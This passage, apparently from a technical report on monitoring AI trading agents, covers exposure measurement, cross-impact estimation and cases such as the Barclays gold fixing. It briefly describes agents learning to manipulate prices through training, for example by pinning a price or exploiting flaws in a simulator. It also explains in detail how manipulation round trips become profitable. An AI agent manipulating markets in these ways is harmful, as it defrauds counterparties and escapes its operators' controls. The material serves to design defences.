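The contract agent's $20,000 charge is questionable. If the agent bought the contract as a genuine hedge, the charge trains it to avoid useful hedges whenever other agents might move the price. The firm could divide the penalty only among agents that traded near the close. In this example, the two buyers would pay $10,000 each, and the $20,000 total would be exactly right. But the contract agent would pay nothing, even if it had learned to buy contracts just before the index agent's predictable purchases.

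Marginal charges work even less well when the penalty has a threshold. Suppose the firm instead charges a flat $30,000 whenever it buys more than 8,000 shares near the close while holding such a contract. If either the index agent or the momentum agent were removed, the firm would still buy 10,000 shares and incur the penalty, so each buyer's marginal charge is zero. The contract agent, which sent no orders that day, pays the full $30,000, and neither buyer has any reason to stop. If the threshold were 15,000 shares, removing any one of the three agents would eliminate the penalty, so each would pay $30,000.

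The firm can catch the first of these errors by removing agents in groups. Removing both buyers cuts the flat penalty from $30,000 to zero, which shows that they caused it together. Testing every group soon becomes impractical, because twenty agents form more than a million groups. The firm can use the control records to limit the tests to groups of agents that share a model, a developer or a desk.

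The calculation also assumes that the other agents would have traded the same way without the index agent. The momentum agent may have bought only because the index agent's purchases had started to raise the price. If so, the index agent's true contribution would be $20,000 instead of $10,000, because the momentum agent would not have bought without it. As with default prices, the firm can find this out only in a simulator.

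Marginal charges can also reward an agent for trading in the opposite direction from the others. If a fourth agent sells 8,000 shares near the close, the firm's net purchases fall to 12,000 and the original penalty falls to $12,000. The seller's marginal charge is −$8,000, which is a bonus, so training will encourage it to sell near the close whenever the others are buying. Setting negative charges to zero removes the bonus.

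## Converting holdings into exposure to a price

Once a firm knows whose positions to count, it has a long list of unlike things, such as 30,000 shares, 400 futures and 1,000 index options. The profit formula needs a single number, the linked exposure $H$, for each price that the agent can move. To get it, the firm multiplies the quantity of each holding by the change in that holding's value per unit change in the price, then adds up the results:

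$$H_p = \sum_i q_i\,\frac{\Delta V_i}{\Delta p}$$

Here $q_i$ is the quantity of holding $i$, negative if the firm is short, and $\Delta V_i$ is the change in the value of one unit when the price $p$ changes by $\Delta p$.

The firm needs a separate sum for each price, even when two prices seem to be for the same thing. *Derivatives' Roles in Manipulation*, by Ledgerwood and Verlinda, lists among its cases the CFTC's action against Parnon Energy and others, who allegedly traded physical crude oil to move futures prices. The alleged targets were calendar spreads, which pair a position in one month's futures with the opposite position in another month's. A system with one line for "crude oil" would have netted the two positions to about zero.

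### Shares, futures and options

A share gains $1 when its price rises by $1, so 30,000 shares count as 30,000. A future on 100 shares counts as about 100, because its price follows the share price closely.

An option counts for its delta, the change in its value for a one-unit change in the price of the underlying. SEBI's order on Jane Street, as reproduced by the National Stock Exchange of India, gives the example of calls on two shares with a strike equal to the current price of ₹100. The calls carry about the same exposure as one share, but with a day left to expiry they might cost ₹1 in total. The amount a firm paid for its options is therefore a very poor guide to its exposure.

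A call has a delta between 0 and 1 and a put has one between −1 and 0. Selling an option reverses the sign. The exchange (NSE) uses a standard formula for delta in NSE's *Standard Operating Procedure for Future Equivalent (FutEq)/(Delta) Intraday Position Limits Monitoring* (2025):

$$\text{delta of a call} = N(d_1), \qquad d_1 = \frac{\ln(S/K) + (r + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2)\,T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}$$

$S$ is the index level, $K$ the strike, $r$ the interest rate, $\sigma$ the annual volatility and $T$ the time to expiry in years. $N(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The delta of a put is $N(d_1) - 1$.

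In NSE's worked example, a trader with the index at 25,000 holds four option positions:

- 1,750,000 calls bought, with a delta of 0.7, count as 1,225,000.
- 25,000 calls sold, with a delta of 0.8, count as −20,000.
- 500,000 puts bought, with a delta of −0.5, count as −250,000.
- 1,550,000 puts sold, with a delta of −0.8, count as 1,240,000.

The total is 2,195,000 units of the index, a cash equivalent of ₹5,488 crore, above the exchange's intraday limit of ₹5,000 crore. The puts that the trader sold contribute the most, and someone looking for bets on a rising index could easily overlook them.

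SEBI says it prefers deltas to the face value of contracts partly because deltas can be added to futures positions. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, part of the international capital rules for banks, similarly requires banks to offset opposite sensitivities to the same risk factor, whichever instruments they come from.

### Index products

An index option is also an option on every share in the index. Under the "look-through approach" in the Basel rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank treats an index product or a stake in a fund as if the bank held the underlying positions directly.

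Suppose the $50 share from the earlier examples makes up 10% of an index that stands at 5,000, and the firm holds 1,000 calls on the index. Each call pays $100 per index point (its multiplier) and has a delta of 0.5. If the share rises by 1% and nothing else changes, the index rises by 0.1%, or 5 points. The calls gain

$$1{,}000 \times 100 \times 0.5 \times 5 = \$250{,}000,$$

as much as a $25 million holding of the share would gain. At $50 a share, that is 500,000 shares, five times the exposure of the closing-price contract.

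For an index weighted by market value, storing index points per dollar is easier than storing percentage weights. A weight changes whenever any share price in the index moves, but the effect of a $1 rise in one share stays the same until the index provider changes the constituents or their share counts. Here, a $1 rise in the share adds 10 points to the index, so each call gains $500.

The firm can now add these calls to its other holdings:

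| Holding | Quantity | Change in value of one unit if the share rises by $1 | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 30,000 | $1 | 30,000 |
| Futures on 100 shares, sold | −400 | $100 | −40,000 |
| Puts on 100 shares, delta −0.4 | 500 | −$40 | −20,000 |
| Index calls | 1,000 | $500 | 500,000 |
| Closing-price contract | 1 | $100,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | | | 570,000 |

The first three rows might be the share desk's only positions. They add up to −30,000, so a penalty calculated from that desk alone would have the wrong sign and would apply to sales near the close instead of purchases.

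A single share has more influence on a concentrated index. On 17 January 2024, the six largest banks in Bank Nifty made up 87.67% of its weight, so a 1% rise in all six lifted the index by nearly 0.9%. SEBI's *Measures for Enhancing Trading Convenience and Strengthening Risk Monitoring in Equity Derivatives* (2025) requires any index with derivatives, other than the main benchmarks, to have at least 14 constituents, with no more than 20% of the weight in the largest and 45% in the top three. Even at the 20% limit, the calls in the example would count as a $50 million holding.

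Index weights capture only the arithmetic effect of a rise in one bank's shares on the index. Other banks' shares may also rise because traders read the first rise as news, and a firm can estimate that link only from price data.

### Settled exposure and inventory

The sum treats 100,000 shares and a contract on 100,000 shares alike, but they are not equally good reasons to push up a price.

Suppose a firm owns 100,000 shares and has no contract. Its agent buys another 100,000, which raises the price from $50 to $51, and the original shares gain $100,000 on paper. To collect that money the firm has to sell, and selling pushes the price back down. If sales move the price as much as purchases do, selling all 200,000 shares lowers the price from $51 to $49, at an average of $50. After subtracting the cost of the purchases, the firm is left with $4.95 million, the same amount it would have received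 by selling its original 100,000 shares straight away.

A cash-settled contract pays out based on the price the agent's trades have moved, without anyone having to sell. The firm should therefore keep separate totals of settled exposure and inventory for each price. Settled exposure comes from contracts that will pay based on the price while the agent's trades are still affecting it, and the profit formula should use this total. Inventory consists of the holdings the firm must still trade to exit.

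Inventory becomes settled exposure if someone has already agreed to buy it at the benchmark price. A broker that holds 100,000 shares and has agreed to sell them to a client at the closing price gains $100,000 for every dollar the close rises. Ledgerwood and Verlinda list "TAS positions" as the alleged targets in the CFTC's case against the trading firm Optiver. These are trades agreed in advance at whatever the day's settlement price turns out to be.

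Options with weeks left to run are in between. Their value rises with the share price today, but the gain disappears if the price drifts back before they expire. The firm keeps the gain only by selling the options while the price is still high.

The exposure sum can mislead when a firm trades while its agent is moving the price. Suppose the agent has pushed a share up by $1, and the firm's options desk then sells calls on 200,000 shares with a delta of 0.5. The desk receives about $100,000 more than it would have at the undisturbed price. But sold calls have a negative delta, so the new position enters the sum as −100,000, which suggests that the high price hurts the firm when the firm has just benefited from it. SEBI alleged a similar pattern in Jane Street's morning trades in Bank Nifty. A position system therefore has to record both what the firm held beforehand and what it trades while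 its agent is moving the price.

### Averages and fixings

Many contracts settle on an average, and an average becomes harder to move as it fills up. Suppose the closing-price contract settled instead on the average price over the last 30 minutes, with trading spread evenly. A lasting $1 rise at the start of the window lifts the average by $1. After 15 minutes the same rise lifts it by 50 cents, and after 27 minutes by 10 cents. The exposure shrinks in step:

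$$H(t) = H \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{volume already in the average}}{\text{expected volume of the whole window}}\right)$$

An exposure that starts at 100,000 falls to 50,000 halfway through the window and to 10,000 with three minutes left. The maximum profit from manipulation depends on the square of the exposure, so it falls faster, from $50,000 to $12,500 and then to $500. An agent with this kind of contract profits most by pushing the price early, though it may then have to keep buying to hold the price up for half an hour.

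The expected volume is a forecast, and the agent's own purchases add to the actual volume. If 900,000 shares have traded at an average of $50.00 and the agent buys 100,000 at $50.50, its trades raise the average by 5 cents.

When a contract settles on an average price, a longer averaging period reduces the effect of each day's price on the settlement. If a contract settles on the average of 21 daily closes, a $1 push at one close moves the average by less than 5 cents, so an exposure of 100,000 counts as about 4,800 on that day. A contract that settles on a single fixing has its full exposure until the fixing and none afterwards. The firm therefore needs each contract's settlement schedule as well as its size to calculate its exposure.

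Standard delta formulas can miss that part of an average is already settled before expiry. NSE's formula uses the current index level and the minutes left to expiry, but has no term for the settled part. If an index's closing level is a half-hour average, as Bank Nifty's was in January 2024, the formula treats a push in the last minute as if it moved the settlement level one for one.

Exchanges also measure positions only now and then. NSE's procedure calls for at least four random snapshots a day. Under *Changes in Future Equivalent (FutEq)/(Delta) Intraday Position Limits Monitoring* (2026), which adapts the procedure to a new closing auction, NSE takes no snapshots from the start of the auction until the index's equilibrium price is known. A firm that checks its own agent should instead measure most often while a price is being set.

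### Where delta fails

Delta measures how much an option's value changes for a small move from the current price. Near expiry, a price move that an agent could cause can change delta completely.

Ignoring interest, a call on the 5,000-point index with a strike of 5,000, a volatility of 15% a year and 30 days left has a delta of about 0.49 if the index is at 4,990 and 0.53 if it is at 5,010. With 30 minutes left, the deltas are 0.04 and 0.96. NSE allows for such swings by giving traders who exceed a limit 15 minutes to get back under it, except late in the day. Its procedure also uses the previous day's volatility, so that traders can predict the calculation. This is fair to traders who must comply with a limit, but it would give a poor estimate of exposure on a day when the market is much more volatile than the day before.

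A firm can even have a delta of zero and still profit from manipulation. Suppose it holds the 1,000 index calls with 30 minutes left and the index at 5,000, and has sold 500 index futures that expire at the same time and also pay $100 a point. The calls count as 50,000 units of the index and the futures as −50,000. A penalty based on delta would be zero. Revaluing both positions after a lasting price move gives a different answer:

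| Share price move | Index move | Change in calls | Change in futures | Firm's gain | Cost of moving the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −$2 | −20 points | −$230,000 | +$1,000,000 | $770,000 | $200,000 |
| −$1 | −10 points | −$220,000 | +$500,000 | $280,000 | $50,000 |
| +$1 | +10 points | +$780,000 | −$500,000 | $280,000 | $50,000 |
| +$2 | +20 points | +$1,770,000 | −$1,000,000 | $770,000 | $200,000 |

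The last column assumes, as in the earlier example, that trading 100,000 shares moves the price by $1. The firm gains from a push in either direction because the calls' delta moves towards 1 as the index rises and towards 0 as it falls.

The opposite position gives a firm a reason to hold a price still. In an illustration in SEBI's circular, one client has sold 400 calls and 400 puts. The face value is 800, but the deltas cancel out, so the delta-adjusted position is zero. If the options have the same strike, this client earns the most when the price finishes exactly at that strike. An agent working for the client could sell into every rise and buy into every fall, and it would look like a trader calming the market.

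The closing-price contract has a milder version of the problem. When the share price is exactly $50.00, the contract gains $100,000 if the price rises $1 and loses nothing if it falls $1, so no single delta describes both moves.

### The Barclays gold fixing

Delta measures exposure least well for a digital option, which pays a fixed sum if a price crosses a level and nothing otherwise. In 2014 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Barclays £26 million in a case that centred on such an option.

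The gold fixing was a twice-daily conference call among five banks. The chairman proposed a price, and each bank declared how many bars of about 400 ounces it would buy or sell. The chairman then moved the price until the total buy and sell amounts were within 50 bars of each other. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2014) to Barclays, the bank had sold a customer a digital option with a notional amount of about $43 million. If the 3 p.m. fixing on 28 June 2012 was above $1,558.96, Barclays would owe the customer 9% of that amount, or about $3.9 million.

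At 3:06, shortly after the chairman raised the proposed price to $1,558.50, Daniel Plunkett, the trader who managed the option, placed an order to sell between 40,000 and 60,000 ounces. Sellers then outweighed buyers by 190 bars. A minute later he withdrew the order, intending to bring the two sides close enough for the chairman to fix the price. Before the chairman could do so, other orders changed, and buyers outweighed sellers by 110 bars. Gold futures were trading at around $1,560, so the next proposed price would probably have been above the barrier. At 3:09 Plunkett ordered the sale of 60,000 ounces, and at 3:10 the chairman fixed the price at $1,558.50, 46 cents below the barrier.

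Plunkett then bought back 60,000 ounces from another Barclays book at a higher price and lost about $114,000, or $1.90 an ounce. The gold was inventory that he had to replace at the market price, but the option's payment for that date had already settled at zero. His book gained $1.75 million on the option, not counting hedges, and Barclays as a whole avoided the $3.9 million payment, which was 34 times the loss on the gold.

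What was the option's delta that afternoon? It depends almost entirely on how uncertain the final price still was. If the fixing is normally distributed around $1,558.50, the size of the delta is:

| Standard deviation of the fixing price | Delta, in ounces of gold |
|---|---|
| $10 | 155,000 |
| $1 | 1,400,000 |
| 10 cents | 400 |

In the last row the exposure is close to zero, yet a rise of 50 cents would still cost Barclays $3.9 million. A penalty that multiplied delta by the observed price change would also have missed Plunkett's final order for a simpler reason. His order kept the price from rising, so the proposed price was $1,558.50 both before and after it.

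The FCA's *Final Notice* (2014) to Plunkett fined him £95,600 and banned him from regulated work. Both he and Barclays settled, and Barclays paid the customer in full. The FCA faulted the bank's controls and its handling of the conflict between selling options on the fixing and helping to set it, but didn't conclude that the bank itself had acted deliberately.

In February 2013, Barclays adopted guidelines that barred traders from joining the fixing for any reason while they were party to an option of this type. A hard limit makes sense close to a barrier because a penalty there would depend on a delta that can change by a factor of thousands within minutes. But if the rule applied only to the trader with the option, a colleague could still have moved the fixing on that trader's behalf. The FCA noted that other Barclays desks sometimes held gold-linked products and could also have benefited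 from misconduct in the fixing.

### Revaluing the portfolio

The remedy is to stop relying on one slope and to calculate the value of the whole portfolio at several prices. If $V(p)$ is the value of all the firm's linked contracts at price $p$, the gain from an order is

$$G = V(p_{\text{with}}) - V(p_{\text{without}}),$$

where the two prices are those with and without the agent's order. When every contract is a simple future, this reduces to $H$ times the price move. For the digital option, with a fixing at $1,558.50 instead of $1,560, it gives $3.9 million on that day's payment, however small the delta was.

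Valuing the whole contract can change that figure. The Barclays option had another payment date a year later, when the customer would receive 18% of the notional amount if gold fixed above $1,633.91, minus anything accrued on the first date. By avoiding the first 9%, Barclays increased the possible later payment by the same amount. If the chance of reaching the higher barrier had been 25%, the expected saving would have been about $2.9 million, ignoring interest.

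Banks already do something similar for capital purposes. The Basel Committee makes them revalue instruments with optionality, including barrier and exotic options, after one upward and one downward shock to each risk factor, and count the losses that delta didn't capture. A manipulation penalty has to count gains instead of losses, and the price moves it tests should be of a size the agent could cause. It also has to test more than two moves, since a contract that pays only if the price finishes between $50.20 and $50.40 would be worthless after both a large rise and a large fall. A sensible set of test prices includes a point on each side of every nearby strike and barrier.

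Computing time is the main obstacle. Valuing the holdings at five test prices for one share is easy, but five prices for each of twelve bank shares make about 244 million combinations. In practice a firm would test each share alone, then a few joint moves, such as all twelve rising together. It could store the results every few minutes and interpolate between them when an order arrives. Interpolation would blur the jump in a contract's value near a barrier, so those contracts need a fresh valuation for each order.

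### Holdings that escape the map

Revaluation works only for contracts that are in the system. Contracts that nobody booked as a tradable position are the most likely to be missing.

Bespoke contracts are an obvious gap, because their terms may exist only in a document or in one desk's spreadsheet. People at Barclays knew about the digital option. The evening before the fixing, Plunkett emailed colleagues that it was his "main event" and that he hoped for "a mini puke to 1558 for fixing". But the FCA also found that Barclays' systems didn't formally record orders in the fixing until February 2013, or separate fixing trades from ordinary gold trades until March, so no automatic check could have matched the order to the option.

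Fees can also depend on a benchmark. Suppose the firm manages a fund that owns 2 million of the $50 shares and charges a quarterly fee of 0.25% of the fund's value at the closing price on the last day of the quarter. A $1 rise in that price adds $5,000 to the fee, which is the same exposure as owning only 5,000 shares. A 20% performance fee due on the same valuation could add exposure equivalent to another 400,000 shares.

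Some loans and bonds contain derivatives, which the BIS calls "embedded derivatives". One example is the right to convert a bond into shares. A bond desk may record such a bond by its face value and interest rate, with nothing to link it to the share price. A loan secured on shares can work like a digital option if the lender can demand repayment once the share price falls below a set level.

A firm can look for missing entries by searching its contracts for the names of benchmarks, though a simple search will miss contracts with unusual wording. It can also check its bank statements against the position system. Every payment whose amount depended on a published price should match an entry, and an unmatched payment suggests a missing contract. This second check would not find a contract like the Barclays option, which paid nothing on the day that mattered.

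## Finding instruments whose prices move together

Revaluing a portfolio works for price links set by a contract, such as the link between an option and its share. Prices can also move together without a contract linking them. For example, traders treat Belgian and French government bonds as near substitutes, so a firm has to estimate from data how far trading in one moves the price of the other.

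*Detecting the risk of cross-product manipulation in the EUREX fixed income futures* (Stenfors, Dilshani and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which France's markets regulator fined Morgan Stanley €20 million. On the morning of 16 June 2015, the bank bought French and German bond futures for 15 minutes, then immediately sold €815 million of French bonds and €340 million of Belgian ones. The regulator concluded that the bank had bought the French futures to push up the bond prices. The 1,890 French futures had a face value of €189 million, about a sixth of the value of the bonds sold. A position system limited to contractual links would have treated the Belgian sales as unrelated to the futures.

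### Correlation and cross-impact

A high correlation between two prices can suggest such a link, but it doesn't measure how trading one instrument affects the price of the other, because both prices can have a common cause. The correlation between French and Belgian bonds was as high as 0.97 in the three years before Morgan Stanley's trades.

Suppose interest-rate news moves two shares by the same random amount each hour, with a standard deviation of $1. Each share's own order flow adds a separate move with a standard deviation of 25 cents. The correlation between the two price changes is then 0.94, even though buying the first share has no effect on the price of the second.

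A low correlation can also hide a link that matters. Suppose order flow moves one stock by about 50 cents an hour, and 40% of each move carries over to a second stock, which also moves by about $1 an hour for unrelated reasons. The correlation is only about 0.2, but a firm with exposure to 1,000,000 shares of the second stock gains $200,000 if its agent pushes the first one up by 50 cents.

The right measure is cross-impact, the effect of trading one instrument on the price of another. One cause is hedging. In an example from *Dynamic Arbitrage from Price-Based Risk Constraints* (Nicolai and Risteska, 2025), a trader buys an index future aggressively, and the dealers who sold it hedge by buying a fund that tracks the same index. Another cause is inference. *An Infinite-Dimensional Insider Trading Game* (Keller and Tseng, 2026) models a market maker who receives orders in many contracts at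 once, some from an informed trader and some random. The market maker uses all the orders to update its beliefs, then prices every contract at its expected payoff, so buying options at one strike can change prices at other strikes.

Correlation is still a reasonable way to choose which pairs to examine. *Nonparametric Estimation of Self- and Cross-Impact* (Hey, Neuman and Tuschmann, 2025) cites earlier findings that trades account for roughly 60–90% of the correlation between price moves in different instruments, depending on the timescale. *Convex Modeling of Price Cross-Impact over Time* (Yinjun-Wang and Udell, 2026) uses return correlation as a stand-in for the correlation of impacts. However, return correlation doesn't show the direction of impact, because the correlation of A with B is the same as that of B with A.

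### The cross-impact matrix

A cross-impact matrix $\Lambda$ has one row and one column for each instrument. The entry $\Lambda_{BA}$ is the price change in B per unit bought of A. For two instruments,

$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta p_A\\ \Delta p_B\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\Lambda_{AA} & \Lambda_{AB}\\ \Lambda_{BA} & \Lambda_{BB}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}q_A\\ q_B\end{pmatrix}+\text{other causes},$$

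where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are net purchases. The diagonal entries are ordinary price impact, the $k$ of the profit formula.

To estimate the matrix, a firm records order flow and price changes over many short intervals and finds the entries that fit best. Here are four intervals for two bond futures, with price changes in cents:

| Interval | Net purchases of A | Net purchases of B | Change in A | Change in B |
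|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 1,000 | −1,000 | −2.5 | −5.8 |
| 3 | −1,000 | 1,000 | −5.5 | −2.2 |
| 4 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1.5 | −0.2 |

When traders bought A, the price of B rose by 1.2 cents on average. When they sold A, it fell by 1.2 cents. Purchases of B were balanced in both cases, so the estimate of $\Lambda_{BA}$ is 1.2 cents per 1,000 contracts. The same method gives the other entries:

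$$\Lambda=\begin{pmatrix}2.0 & 0.5\\ 1.2 & 3.0\end{pmatrix}$$

The rest of the price changes came from news that moved both futures by 4 cents, up in intervals 1 and 4 and down in the others. This news raised the correlation between the two prices to 0.86. An analyst who compared only the prices would expect a 3-cent push in B to raise A by about 2.3 cents, but the true effect is half a cent.

Suppose each contract gains $10 for every one-cent rise in its price, and the firm has a settled exposure to B equal to 5,000 contracts. Its agent buys 1,000 contracts of A. B rises by 1.2 cents and the firm gains $60,000 on its exposure, while the agent loses $10,000 if the price of A later drifts back. The firm has no orders in B's order book. In the profit formula, the position in B is equivalent to 3,000 contracts of A, and a penalty on orders in A could use that number.

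### Estimates from real orders

Real data needs a more complicated model, because impact fades over time and grows more slowly than order size. Hey and colleagues use

$$P^{\ell}_{t_{i+1}}-P^{\ell}_{t_0}=\sum_{k}\sum_{j\le i}G^{(\ell,k)}_{i-j}\,h(Q^{k}_{t_j})+\epsilon^{\ell}_{t_i}.$$

The price change in instrument $\ell$ is a sum over all earlier trades $Q$ in every instrument $k$. The function $h$ reduces the weight of large trades, for example by taking a square root, and $G$ sets how much of each trade's effect remains after a given time. $G$ is in effect a separate cross-impact matrix for each delay. The method finds $G$ by least squares, with constraints that make impact fade smoothly.

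The team applied this to orders from the investment firm Capital Fund Management between 2012 and 2022, concentrating on about 1,500 large orders in three corn futures with different expiry dates. Because the data was sparse, they added artificial orders by randomly assigning market trades to imaginary traders. With one contract, the model explained 4.8% of the variation in prices. Adding the related contracts raised this to between 6.3% and 6.5%, so cross-impact was detectable, but the model still left more than 93% of the variation unexplained. More liquid contracts had stronger and more lasting effects on less liquid ones than the reverse. The team found the same kind of asymmetry in 2024 order flow for highly correlated American shares.

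One weakness of estimates like these, for a firm that wants to catch manipulation, is that order flow also responds to news. If good news makes traders buy A and also raises the price of B, the regression may attribute the rise in B to the purchases of A. A firm could reduce this error by randomising the timing of some orders that its agent has to place anyway.

The other weakness is that, for futures near expiry, the team excluded trading during the settlement period to avoid its peculiarities. That is sensible for estimating typical impact, but a manipulator has the most reason to trade during settlement.

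### Government-bond futures on Eurex

Stenfors and colleagues looked for links that a spoofer could exploit among eight contracts on Eurex, a European derivatives exchange. The contracts were ten-year German, French and Italian bond futures and five-year German bond futures, each with a March and a June expiry. The data contained every order-book update for these contracts on 2 March 2020, which came to more than 10 million.

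The idea was to test whether a lopsided order book in a "source" contract predicts the next price change in a "response" contract. For the best $n$ price levels, the imbalance is

$$x_n=\frac{\text{bids}-\text{offers}}{\text{bids}+\text{offers}},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. The researchers sampled moments with unusually large imbalances, then recorded whether the response contract's price next went up or down. They dropped a sample if the source's own best prices changed first, which typically removed between 71% and 92% of the observations. They then fitted a separate logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a rise, for each of the 64 combinations of source and response. Eight of these paired a contract with itself.

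German and French futures were linked, including across maturities. Italian futures were largely isolated from both, which the researchers attribute to Italy's lower credit rating. Links from March to June contracts were nearly always stronger than links from June to March. The March contracts were much more liquid, with about 7 times the volume of the June contracts for Germany and Italy and 14 times for France.

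In one example, a trader places an order to buy 247 French March contracts at the third-best price. According to the model, this adds 17.6 percentage points to the probability that the five-year German June contract's next price move is upward. That increase is worth €1.89 per German contract to someone waiting to sell. An order for 1,277 of the German contracts adds only 5.5 points to the same probability for the French contract.

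The direction matches a real spoofing case that the researchers describe. In May 2014, a NatWest trader placed an order to buy $21 million of Treasury bond futures and cancelled it about three seconds later. In between, the bank sold $2 million of Treasury bonds, which are less liquid than the futures. NatWest pleaded guilty to fraud in 2021.

But the Eurex data contains no evidence of misconduct. Nearly all the imbalances may have come from honest orders, and the researchers write that their model is "not capable of discovering actual cross-product manipulation". They suggest that such manipulation may be widespread, but their results concern only whether it is feasible. Even feasibility is uncertain, since news could make the French order book lopsided just before it moves German prices. One of the profit estimates is also odd. An order for 101 Italian June contracts appears to raise the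 probability for the five-year German June contract by 19.3 points, more than in the French example, although Italian and German futures otherwise had little connection. The link may be real, but a search over many pairs can also produce such results by chance.

### Conditions that rule out profitable round trips

A cross-impact matrix can imply that an agent could profit from its own price impact alone, without any outside position. Nicolai and Risteska give an example with an index future and a less liquid fund on the same index. Buying one future raises the future's price by 0.50 and the fund's by 1.50. Buying one unit of the fund raises the fund's price by 0.50 and the future's by 0.05. All these effects are temporary.

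An agent buys one future and sells one unit of the fund. Together the two orders raise the future's price by 0.45 and the fund's by 1.00, so the agent pays 0.45 more for the future, receives 1.00 more for the fund, and gains 0.55. When it reverses both trades, it gains another 0.55. It ends with no position and a profit of 1.10.

For two instruments with temporary, linear impact, no such trade exists if

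$$\Lambda_{AA}\Lambda_{BB}\ \ge\ \left(\frac{\Lambda_{AB}+\Lambda_{BA}}{2}\right)^2.$$

In this example the left side is 0.25 and the right side is about 0.60, so the matrix fails. The matrix for the bond futures passes, with 6 on the left and about 0.72 on the right. With more instruments and dates, the general condition is that no combination of trades that starts and ends with no position has a negative expected cost. *How to build a cross-impact model from first principles* (2020) compares candidate formulas for the matrix and lists some that violate its arbitrage conditions.

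A failed test usually suggests an estimation error, because other traders would compete away such an easy profit. If the firm trains its agent in a simulator built on that matrix, the agent may learn a manipulation that works only in the simulator.

Passing the test at each moment isn't enough if liquidity changes. Yinjun-Wang and Udell show that manipulation can become profitable when a liquid period closely follows an illiquid one. Suppose buying 1,000 shares raises the price by $1 in the illiquid period but by only 10 cents in the liquid one, and 80 cents of the first rise remains when the market becomes liquid. An agent buys 1,000 shares in the illiquid period, which costs $1,000 in price impact. Once the market is liquid, it sells 4,000 shares at 40 cents above the undisturbed price and earns $1,600. It later buys back 3,000 shares in three widely spaced lots, which cost $100 each in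 price impact, and ends with a $300 profit.

Yinjun-Wang and Udell change the formula so that every combination of trades has a non-negative cost. This keeps a portfolio optimiser from choosing an illegal trade, but it doesn't change the market, so a penalty built on the altered model could miss a round trip that is profitable in practice.

Concave impact creates a more basic conflict, because models that fit the data better can allow price manipulation. Hey and colleagues prove that manipulation is possible in a broad class of models where impact is nonlinear and starts at a finite level before it decays. *Price manipulation in nonlinear transient impact models* (2026) shows that with a common type of slowly fading impact, which is infinite at the instant of the trade, any departure from linear impact allows a profitable round trip, even with a cap on trading speed. Some concave models don't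 allow manipulation, notably one in which impact fades exponentially. But square-root impact fits the corn data about twice as well as linear impact, and Hey and colleagues use it although they can't rule out manipulation. A firm can reasonably use the better-fitting model to estimate links and a linear one to check them.

Cross-impact also matters for honest trades. In a test on crude-oil futures from 2004 to 2011, Yinjun-Wang and Udell simulated a trader who bought one expiry and sold another. The two prices had a correlation of 0.96, so the impacts of the two legs partly cancelled. The estimated cost was 6.9 basis points (hundredths of a percent) under a model without cross-impact or fading, but 2.7 for the same trades under the full model. The comparison favours the full model because that model was also the standard used to judge the results, and the trading volumes were simulated. Still,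 a monitor that adds up the impact of each leg separately would probably overstate the effect of a spread trade.

### Products that trade by a published rule

Some investment products must trade when prices change. A volatility-managed fund, for example, holds more shares when prices have recently been stable and fewer when they have been volatile. An agent that moves prices can therefore cause the fund to trade, and the fund's trades move prices again. If the fund holds several assets, moving the price of one can make it sell the others too.

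Nicolai and Risteska test whether this feedback makes manipulation profitable. Let $u$ be the agent's trades over time and $v$ the trades that the rule forces. Total order flow is $q = u + v$, and prices respond to the total through an impact matrix $\mathcal{I}$. The forced trades depend in turn on prices, so $v = -\mathcal{K}q$, where $\mathcal{K}$ combines the fund's size, its rule and the market's price impact. Solving for $q$ gives $(I+\mathcal{K})^{-1}u$, and the agent's expected cost is

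$$\tfrac12\,u^{\top}\hat{H}u,\qquad \hat{H}=\mathcal{I}(I+\mathcal{K})^{-1}+\left[\mathcal{I}(I+\mathcal{K})^{-1}\right]^{\top}.$$

Each eigenvalue of $\hat{H}$ measures the cost of one basic pattern of trades. The test covers only round trips, which are patterns that end with no position. If the smallest of their eigenvalues is negative, some round trip makes money.

The simplest case has two days. If the agent buys one share on the first day, the fund buys $k$ shares on the second. With a price impact of $\eta$ per share,

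$$\hat{H}=\eta\begin{pmatrix}2 & k\\ k & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalue for buying on the first day and selling on the second is $\eta(2-k)$, which is negative when $k$ exceeds 2. For example, suppose a share starts at $50, the price impact is $1 per 10,000 shares, and $k = 3$. The agent buys 10,000 shares at $51. The next day it sells them while the fund buys 30,000, so the price is $52 and the agent makes $10,000. Without the fund, it would have sold at $49 and lost $20,000.

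Manipulating a volatility rule is less direct. The agent pushes the price up and down to raise measured volatility, then trades against the fund as the fund sells and later buys back. The agent doesn't need to hold a large position for long, and the method works best in calm markets, where a small disturbance changes measured volatility the most.

For a typical rule on one asset, Nicolai and Risteska estimate that manipulation becomes possible once the linked holdings exceed 0.165 days of trading volume, or $825 million in a fund market with $5 billion of daily volume. When the linked holdings equal a full day's volume, manipulation is possible in 66.8% of the simulated conditions. For rules covering two, four or eight assets, the share is between 79% and 94%. These figures depend on assumed price impact and a horizon of 126 days, and they show only that a profitable trade exists in the model,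 not that anyone has made one.

To find these links, a firm can keep a list of products with published rules, recording each product's approximate size and the assets it holds. The links don't appear in the firm's own contracts, and an estimate from a quiet month may miss them because the funds barely traded. The firm can mostly leave out funds that weight shares by market value, because a price change doesn't force them to rebalance.

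### Searching 5,000 instruments

A large firm might trade 5,000 instruments, which form 12,497,500 pairs. Testing every pair with a 1% false positive rate would produce about 125,000 false links. If 10,000 pairs are really linked and the test detects 80% of them, only about 6% of the detected links are real. Testing each direction separately doubles the number of tests.

A stricter test would only partly solve the problem. To expect just one false link among 12.5 million pairs, the firm would have to ignore any estimate less than about five standard errors from zero. It would then miss many real links, especially those involving instruments that seldom trade.

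It is better to test fewer pairs. Contractual links should come first because they need no statistical test. The firm can then group instruments by economic connection, such as issuer, industry or maturity, or start from the positions it actually holds:

| Search | Tests | False links at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 12,497,500 | About 125,000 |
| Pairs within 100 groups of 50 | 122,500 | About 1,225 |
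| From 50 instruments the agent trades to 200 estimated exposures | 10,000 | About 100 |

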